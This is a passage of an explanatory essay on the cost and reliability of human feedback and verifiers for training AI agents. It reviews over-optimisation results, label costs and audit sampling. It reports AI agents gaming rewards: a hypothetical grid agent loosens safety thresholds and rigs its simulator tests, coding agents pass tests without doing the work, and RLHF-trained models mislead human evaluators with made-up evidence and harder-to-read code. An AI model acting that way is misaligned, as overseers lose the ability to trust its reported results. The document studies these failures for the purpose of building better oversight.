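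They propose scoring the agent from the start and end of training twice, once with the judge that trained it and once with a panel of judges it never trained against. If the score rises by 30 points with the training judge but only 10 with the panel, the panel's scores support only a third of the improvement. They also recommend measuring the judge's errors at both points. A developer could split about 300 human labels evenly between attempts from the start and end of training. If the judge's accuracy began at 90%, that would be enough to detect a fall of roughly seven points or more.

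## Whether stronger agents need more human feedback or less

A stronger agent may need less human feedback to learn a task because it can already do most of it. But it is also better at winning approval without doing the task, and its mistakes can be harder for people to spot. It can therefore take less feedback to raise the agent's score but more to justify trusting that score.

### The case for less

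If a pretrained model can already tell a finished task from an unfinished one, feedback only has to select a behaviour the model could already produce, not teach it the goal. This fits the finding by Mao and colleagues that the same training helped a model far more at the end of its pretraining than near the start.

Larger models may also be no quicker to exploit a faulty reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less. Both reached their best true reward at almost the same distance from their starting policies, and the reward model overestimated both by about the same amount. But the researchers tried only two sizes and warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model.

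Human verdicts can distinguish two behaviours only if they differ on the attempts people judged. For example, one policy might book the cheapest suitable flight, while another books the cheapest flight on the first page of results. If the cheapest flight was on the first page in every labelled attempt, both policies receive the same verdicts. The labels then don't favour the right policy, even if the model can interpret the request correctly.

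### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising a learned reward after the true reward has stopped rising. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022. Tracking the true reward with people would have taken an enormous number of labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. For each pair of responses, they always labelled the one this model scored higher as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against a small model and used the large one to score the results.

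They measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each response has become. If every response the new policy writes is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as before, the divergence is 1 nat. Picking the best of *n* responses gives a divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000.

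With *d* as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward:

best of *n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Roughly, *α* is the rate at which true reward rises at first, and *β* is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For best of *n*, the true reward peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, and the gain is back to zero by *d* = 5. A better reward model with *β* = 0.1 would double both the peak reward and the *d* at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

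Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to responses unlike any in the labelled data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the error were simple noise, picking high scores would partly mean picking lucky ones, so the true reward would rise less than predicted, but it would still rise.

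More labels raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. Christiano and colleagues taught a backflip with only 900 comparisons, but their reward model had to recognise a single movement, whereas this one had to judge answers to a broad range of written instructions. The threshold may also be peculiar to this set-up. Larger reward models didn't cross it much sooner here, but some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted that finding.

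The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose developers split the distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. Adding up the rounds gives

*R* = *k* × (*d*/*k*)(*α* − *β* ln(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d* + *β* ln *k*)

so the extra rounds add *βd* ln *k*. To travel twice as far at the same average gain per unit of distance, a developer would need twice as many rounds of labelling. This assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

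### What later work added

Some developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, though a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as response length, which is an argument for larger ones.

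Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one:

gain ≤ *σ* √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *σ* is the spread of true rewards among possible responses, *K* is the divergence the policy may use, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, so the labels can't help a policy do better than picking the best of those responses. The best of *N* random draws from a bell curve improves only as √(2 ln *N*).

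If every response is relevant (*p* = 1), a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9*σ*, and a million allow at most 5.4*σ*. Multiplying the labels by a thousand therefore raises the maximum gain by 38%. The formula also implies that labels support a divergence of about ln(*pM*), which is roughly 7 nats for a thousand comparisons and 14 for a million. To double the divergence a policy can usefully cover, a developer has to square the number of labels.

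The two cases therefore concern different kinds of strength. A better starting model needs fewer labels because it has less distance to cover, but a stronger optimiser covers more distance, and the number of labels it needs grows very quickly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained much smaller reward models on the labeled pairs, then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest model, a curve in √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, a curve in ln *M* explained 99.0%, and a curve in √*M* explained 80.3%. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, but returns clearly diminish fast. The trend held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

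These experiments did not include policy training or human labelling. The theory also assumes that developers choose the pairs before learning about the rewards. Asghari and colleagues instead chose comparisons as the policy changed and matched the usual result with about a tenth of the labels, so real systems may need fewer labels than the curve implies.

### The argument about bits and catastrophe

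*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the case for more feedback to the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever policy maximises a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A developer who foresaw this could rule it out, but there are too many such possibilities to list in advance.

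The formal argument compares two baselines. A policy chosen with no knowledge of the world, such as a robot with an untrained network that simply falls over, is useless but does little harm. An expert agent pursuing an arbitrary objective does far worse, because it rearranges the world for a purpose unrelated to anything people value. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. They prove that staying above the threshold requires

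bits ≥ *D* / *a*

The left side is the information that the agent's objective contains about the true objective. *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. *a* is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

Dividing by *a* makes the requirement large. Any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify enough of them that at least one will probably be attainable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, that takes about a million outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and the arbitrary objective scores 0.001. *D* is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or 4 billion if the chance is one in a billion.

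Four million bits is a lot, but DeepMind's raters made 5.1 million marks for one simulated household. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. However, *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and a long description doesn't by itself make an outcome rare. *D* reaches terabytes only if almost every conceivable outcome is unsafe. That may be true if the outcomes include every possible recording of the future, since most of those would be noise, but a person can rule out noise in one sentence.

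The theorem excludes that shortcut by assuming that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. This assumption matters most and is the least realistic. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the proof to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But people's preferences also have structure across groups, and a pretrained model has learned a good deal of it.

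The bits can also come from sources other than verdicts. The theorem counts all the information in the objective about what people want, and a reward model built on a pretrained network has absorbed some of that from human writing. If the requirement were 4 billion bits, collecting them at one bit per verdict would be infeasible, but text could supply part of them.

Two further assumptions limit how far the result applies to real agents. It assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that what people value is unrelated to what the agent can bring about. When people judge an agent's actual attempts, they judge outcomes it did bring about, so they don't need to plan for every contingency. Marklund and colleagues propose continual feedback, with the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of, though they haven't shown when this would be enough.

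The agent in the theorem is also a perfect maximiser. But they prove that even an objective with very little information can lead to better results than doing nothing, provided the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. This resembles the peak that Gao and colleagues measured. The proof doesn't show how hard is too hard or how large the benefit would be.

### Verifiers that improve with the agent

The Qwen team claims in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve, so developers have to keep improving the verifier too. The most direct evidence is the team's coding experiment, in which legitimate successes fell late in training unless a regularly updated monitor penalised shortcuts.

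This shows that one fixed verifier failed and that a better one helped, but not that the updates were necessary, because the team didn't report a run with the monitor left unchanged. If that run had done as well, a good fixed monitor would have been enough for this agent. The team leaves to future work a full training loop in which the judge and the agent improve in turn.

Its experiments on web pages show another way to fix a verifier. Judges that looked only at code and screenshots rewarded longer code, and the model learned to write more and more of it. The team replaced them with a judge that plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, runs them in a live browser, and scores what happens. Code length then stayed stable and test scores were higher. This single change in what the judge could observe removed the exploit, so the team did not need to update the judge repeatedly during the run.

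Verifiers can also improve when the models behind them improve. Given the same instructions for judging whole software projects, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best of several attempts on 70.4% of tasks, Qwen 3.7 Plus on 67.3% and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 62.6%. Switching to a stronger judge requires no extra human labels, except to check the judge itself.

Human feedback can also come from ordinary use. The Qwen team collected 125,528 records of its company's engineers working with a coding assistant, and had a model infer from each reply whether the engineer was satisfied. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% positive, since people tend to move on when the work is right. The team then trained a model to make the approved stretches of work more likely and the rejected ones less likely. It solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to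 imitate all the records equally. On an internal benchmark, the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%. Nobody had to grade attempts as a separate job, but some engineers may have seemed satisfied because they hadn't noticed a mistake.

### When people approve wrong answers

Fresh labels fix an exploit only if people can recognise it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder to recognise.

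One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other task was to write a program. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which imitates how the evaluators checked code in a pilot study.

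The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know which outputs came from the trained model. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
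|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. After training, the evaluators did about as well as guessing, or worse.

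The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their mistakes didn't come from a lack of effort. The programs were harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on simple tests, which wrong programs now often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but was much easier to reject. On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself.

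A comparison run suggests the flawed reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The models were small by today's standards and the time limits short, so the effect may differ in size with current agents and careful reviewers. The programming experiment also used an imitation of human approval. Still, the results show how feedback can fail unnoticed. A developer who saw approval rise by 14 points would conclude that training had worked, and new labels from the same evaluators would seem to confirm it.

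### Judging research proposals

People also struggle when there is no correct answer to check against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

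At first, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgements that a researcher had marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from confident judgements with a gap of at least two points between the proposals. On the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. That estimate comes from 85 pairs, so its margin of error is at least nine points, and it applies to pairs chosen for being clear.

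The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting.

Part of the problem is specific to the test. Models placed too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, which the researchers were told not to do. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that both sides had too little to go on, since people had about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 had few tokens and no web search. More time might raise human agreement, but each verdict would take longer to collect.

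For training, the low agreement between experts matters more than the models' scores. If two experts disagree on nearly half of all comparisons, the reward depends heavily on which expert the developer asks. More labels would average out individual tastes, but they wouldn't show whether the average opinion is right.

### Help from AI critics

One response is to give human graders an AI assistant that points out flaws. In the web-agent study by Rosset and colleagues, annotators changed about one outcome verdict in six after reading a model judge's reasoning. Even a detailed written checklist can help. The Qwen team found that people evaluating web pages agreed more when they had one, partly because they were less inclined to favour attractive pages that didn't work.

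Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved 29.6% of wrong programs before the model's training and 47.9% after it. To undo this increase, a critic would have to get evaluators to reject 38% of the wrong programs they would otherwise approve, without making them reject more correct ones.

Wen and colleagues note that few studies of such assistance have tested it on subtle, misleading errors. The Rosset result has a similar gap, because a verdict can change without becoming correct. Critics could also fail in the same way as the agents they review, since training them on people's approval could make their criticism more persuasive but no more accurate.

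A critic is most useful when it points to something a person can check, such as an input that makes a program crash, because the person then doesn't have to trust the critic's opinion. Research proposals allow few checks of this kind, and a model that predicts experts' preferences little better than chance can't replace them.

### Raising a score and trusting it

Human feedback can raise an agent's score even when the verdicts are few, noisy and concentrated on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds, as long as it makes good behaviour more likely than bad. The verdicts justify confidence in that score only if they show how often the agent fails on the tasks people will give it, including failures that look like success.

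The second job gets harder as the agent improves, because failures become rare. The table shows how many randomly sampled attempts people would have to judge to estimate a failure rate to within a quarter of its value, with 95% confidence and assuming no grading errors.

| True failure rate | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 250 |
| 2% | 3,000 |
| 0.2% | 31,000 |

A developer might therefore need thousands of human verdicts to measure the reliability of an agent that learned a task from 50, and would need a new sample after further training. A developer who only wants to know that the failure rate is below 20% can stop much sooner, so the number of verdicts needed depends on how much harm a failure would do.

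Even a large sample covers only the situations it came from. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Reviewers' errors can also make failures look rarer than they are. If reviewers approve 48% of wrong programs, as they did for the trained model, a true failure rate of 2% looks like about 1%. A developer who knows how often reviewers miss errors can correct for this. But if reviewers miss one kind of failure every time, collecting more of their verdicts won't reveal it, and the developer needs a more reliable check on at least some of the attempts. Wen and colleagues could measure how often people were fooled only because the researchers had full test suites for the programs and answers from readers who had worked without a time limit.

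## What human verification costs as tasks get longer

A few thousand human verdicts are affordable when each takes five minutes. Work that would take an expert days takes much longer to judge, and fewer people are qualified to judge it.

### Pricing a training run

The cost of grading a training run is

cost = *H* × (*m* / 60) × *w* + *A* × *p* + *B*

*H* is the number of human verdicts, *m* the minutes each one takes, and *w* the reviewer's hourly wage. *A* is the number of automatic verdicts, *p* the price of each, and *B* the cost of building the verifier. The formula leaves out the cost of computing the attempts, because developers pay it whichever way they grade.

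The table applies the formula to the earlier example of a run with 51,200 attempts. All the prices are assumptions: $100 an hour for a skilled reviewer, 10 cents for an automatic verdict, and $20,000 for the verifier, enough to pay for 200 hours of skilled review.

| Who grades the attempts | Review hours | Human verdicts | Automatic verdicts | Verifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, at five minutes each | 4,270 | $427,000 | – | – | $427,000 |
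| Verifier, with a 1% audit at five minutes each | 43 | $4,300 | $5,100 | $20,000 | $29,400 |
| Verifier, with a 1% audit at one hour each | 512 | $51,200 | $5,100 | $20,000 | $76,300 |

Building the verifier accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of the audited run if each review takes five minutes. If each review takes an hour, the 512 human verdicts make up that share instead. An hour is plausible, since Sun and colleagues needed about 47 minutes of human work for each computer-use attempt, counting every annotator.

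The cost of human grading depends heavily on the wage. Christiano and colleagues priced their labellers at the US minimum wage in 2017. At that rate, people could grade the whole run for about $31,000, but few people who can review software or medical paperwork would work for that. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run or are piloting agents. Teams said even the most expensive models cost little to run compared with the labour of doctors or senior engineers. A model judge may still become expensive if it must read very long records. At $1 per verdict instead of 10 cents, the automatic verdicts in the table would cost as much as the one-hour audit.

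At these prices, a verifier with a 1% audit becomes cheaper than human review after about 2,500 attempts if a human verdict takes five minutes, and after about 200 if it takes an hour. Longer reviews therefore favor automation, but longer tasks usually need a more elaborate verifier. If *B* also rose twelvefold, the break-even point would return to about 2,400 attempts. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed needed months to collect and label data for their test sets.

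### Review time and task length

METR measures how long a task an agent can handle. It pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, times them, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that chance is one half. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the agent's running time.

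The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tested. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon at 12 hours or 62.

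The amount of review these tasks need depends on how long it takes to check a task compared with doing it. The next table assumes that checking takes 10% as long, so a 50-minute task needs a five-minute review. It also assumes a 40-hour working week.

| Time a skilled person needs for the task | Time to review one attempt | Verdicts per reviewer per week | Hours for 512 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
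| 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 480 | 43 |
| 8 hours | 48 minutes | 50 | 410 |
| 27 hours | 2.7 hours | 15 | 1,380 |

If developers kept training on tasks at the limit of what agents can do, and the 10% stayed the same, the hours needed for the same number of verdicts would grow about tenfold in a year.

A developer who keeps the review budget at 43 hours gets far fewer verdicts and notices problems later. Suppose the agent uses a trick that fools the verifier in 1% of its attempts. A random audit needs about 100 verdicts on average to find it. With 512 verdicts spread over 100 updates, that takes about 20 updates. If each review takes 2.7 hours, the same budget covers only 16 verdicts, and the average wait is more than 600 updates, six times the length of the run.

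Qualified reviewers also become hard to find. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them. A reviewer may not have to repeat such work, but usually needs enough expertise to do it.

METR's horizons may also overstate how well agents do on tasks that need human judgement, because software can check success on most of METR's tasks. The November update added some tasks where it can't. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents are still weak at these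 tasks, for which developers most need human verdicts.

### Checking compared with doing

The 10% in the table is a guess, and the true share must vary widely. A task can take days and still have a result that is easy to score. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. A timer can measure the improvement, though someone still has to check that the faster script does the same job. There is no similarly simple way to score a research plan that took eight hours to write.

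Studies rarely time the checking separately from the rest of the human's work. In the METR experiment, people working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those hours include giving instructions, reading the agent's work and deciding what to try next, so the experiment shows that a better agent saves human time overall, but not whether it shortens the checking.

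Checking can also be open-ended. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people generally know when they have finished making something, but it is less obvious when to stop checking, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it might look like. A reviewer who stops after five minutes may therefore not have checked the task fully, and a fixed time limit saves money partly by letting more errors through.

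*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, argues that checking a coding agent's solution is becoming harder than finding one, a reversal of the traditional view. The team's experiments support this claim for the reliability of checks, since its agents learned to pass tests without doing the work, but don't show that a person needs longer to check a program than to write it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best models scored 65% on average, and the evaluation took more work than most standard benchmarks do.

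### How teams check agents in use

Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. Human review was the most common way of evaluating these agents (74%), followed by model judges (52%) and fixed rules (42%). Teams could name several methods, and 39% combined a model judge with human review.

Only 31 respondents answered this question, so the 74% represents 23 systems and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. The survey is more than a year old, and agents have since become much more capable.

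Most of these teams kept reviews short by limiting how much the agent did before each one. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. One team's agent proposed fixes for faults in a live computer system, and engineers approved each fix before it ran. Frequent review avoids having to judge days of work at once, but it gives up much of the labour that a long-running agent could save.

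The survey describes how people check deployed agents, not how they grade them in training. Only one of the 20 teams interviewed used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Others said such training took considerable effort and they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. The teams' review methods would still suit a training run, because deployment and training both produce far more attempts than people can read.

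### Choosing which attempts to review

Random audits are the simplest way to stretch review time. Every attempt is equally likely to be selected, so the sample's error rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the whole run. With 512 verdicts and a true rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. But reviewers spend most of their hours on attempts the verifier graded correctly, and the sample may miss rare errors.

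Developers can find more errors per hour by reviewing attempts on which two verifiers disagree. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose two verifiers disagree on 10% of the 51,200 attempts. The verdict used in training is wrong in 40% of those cases and in 5% of the cases where the verifiers agree.

| | Attempts | Wrong verdicts | Errors found in 512 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
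| Verifiers disagree | 5,120 | 2,048 | 205 |
| Verifiers agree | 46,080 | 2,304 | 26 |
| Random sample of all attempts | 51,200 | 4,352 | 44 |

Reviewing disagreements finds nearly five times as many errors as random sampling. But more than half of all errors are in attempts where the verifiers agree, and a reviewer who looks only at disagreements will miss them. An agent can also learn a trick that fools both verifiers, and training will make that trick more common without causing any disagreement. This risk is greater when both verifiers are language models, because leading models tend to make similar mistakes.

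A mixed sample avoids this blind spot. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, every team with a model judge also used human review. The judge rated its confidence in each of the agent's responses, experts reviewed the low-confidence ones, and some teams also had people check a random share of the rest. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer has to weight each group by its true size. If reviewers examined 256 attempts from each group in the table, about 22% of the verdicts they checked would be wrong, but the weighted estimate would be the correct 8.5%.

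METR also concentrates its review on suspicious attempts when it measures time horizons. It runs each model about 1,000 times, with six attempts per task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible reward hacking, and several people then check the flagged attempts. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

### Reviewing a long task in stages

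A reviewer can also judge a long attempt in parts and stop at the first serious mistake. For example, a 27-hour task might have nine stages that each take 18 minutes to review. If the agent gets each stage right 90% of the time, it completes all nine in about 39% of attempts. A reviewer who stops at the first failure reads 6.1 stages on average, which takes 1.8 hours instead of 2.7. The verdict also identifies the stage that went wrong, which is more informative than failing the attempt as a whole.

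The saving depends on mistakes being final. Agents often repair an error later, and a reviewer who stopped at the error would fail a successful attempt. A reviewer may also pass a failed attempt because every stage looks right, even though the parts don't work together. Someone also has to define the stages, and an agent that solves the task another way may not go through them.

Mistakes are often easier to recognise after the attempt has finished. *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) describes a way to reuse this hindsight. Several models read a complete record and identify the action that caused the problem. Developers then turn the findings into short questions that a cheaper judge can apply to every later attempt. For an agent that handles refunds, one question might be "Did the agent check the order date before it paid?" Brown would reserve human experts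 for the most consequential questions: whether a behaviour is good, whether the goal is the intended one, and whether the agent pursued it acceptably.

This applies one expensive review to many attempts, but the questions cover only mistakes that someone has already found. Brown cautions that several models can agree and still be wrong. He works for Prime Intellect, which sells tools for this kind of training, and his talk includes no measurement of how much human time the method saves.

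### Feedback from people already using an agent

People who use an agent for their own work judge its results anyway. If developers can learn from those judgements, the extra review time in the cost formula falls almost to zero. The Qwen team's experiment with its company's senior engineers, mentioned earlier, relied on such judgements. An engineer who replies "no, revert it" is rejecting the work, and one who explains the same request again probably is too. An engineer who accepts the result and asks for a new feature is approving it.

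The model that labelled each reply positive, negative or neutral had to quote the engineer as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. It separately recorded whether a complaint was fair, since an engineer might blame the assistant for following instructions correctly. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral. If each conversation had one opening request, the positive and negative replies came to about 96,000 usable judgements. Collecting that many at five minutes each would take about 8,000 hours.

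The team chose not to train a reward model on these labels, because it expected the agent to exploit the gap between such a model and what users want. It trained the agent on the conversations directly. For each stretch of work that an engineer had approved or rejected, the method calculates

*a* = ln(probability now / probability before training) − *z*

where *z* is a running average of the same logarithm over other stretches. The loss is −*σ*(*βa*) for approved work and −*σ*(−*βa*) for rejected work, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Here *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), and *β* sets how sharply the method reacts. Training therefore raises *a* for approved work and lowers it for rejected work. The push is strongest at *a* = 0 and fades as the model moves in the right direction. With *β* = 0.1, for instance, it has dropped to about 40% of its full strength once a rejected stretch reaches *a*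 = −20. The model learns to imitate neutral work in the ordinary way.

Compared with imitating all the conversations equally, this method gained 13.3 points on Aone-bench, the company's private benchmark. The gains on public benchmarks were smaller: 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 5.1 on OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow the instructions of the software that runs them.

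A simpler method weighted each token according to the feedback, and its results depended heavily on the weight for rejected work. Plain imitation averaged 41.8% on three software benchmarks. Reducing the weight for rejected work to 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving out the rejected work gave 37.2%. Much of the code in a rejected stretch is evidently still worth learning from.

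Part of the 13.3-point gain may come from the training method rather than the engineers' judgements. Running the same method with shuffled labels would separate the two. Aone-bench may also resemble the training conversations more closely than public benchmarks do, which would make its gain a poor predictor of gains on other companies' software.

Most users say nothing about quality, and their silence is hard to interpret. An engineer who moves on may be satisfied, may have given up, or may not have checked the result yet. Labeling doubtful cases neutral prevents many wrong labels, but it leaves nearly six rejections for every approval. An agent trained on such data sees far more examples of what annoyed people than of what pleased them.

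The users are also a selected group. Senior engineers can often spot a bad change, but a customer who asks an agent to compare insurance policies may have no way to tell whether the comparison is right. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and those who find it useless stop using it. Their feedback therefore covers the tasks they already trust it with and provides little information about those they never tried.

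Approval of work that only looks finished is harder to correct. An engineer may thank the assistant for a change that breaks something a week later, and training will then reinforce the faulty work. The labelling model cannot easily detect such faults because the team removed long tool outputs from the records before giving them to the model. Later events, such as a bug report or a reversed change, could expose some of these mistakes, but they arrive slowly and can be hard to trace to a particular action. An insurance team in the study by Pan and colleagues learned of its agent's mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.
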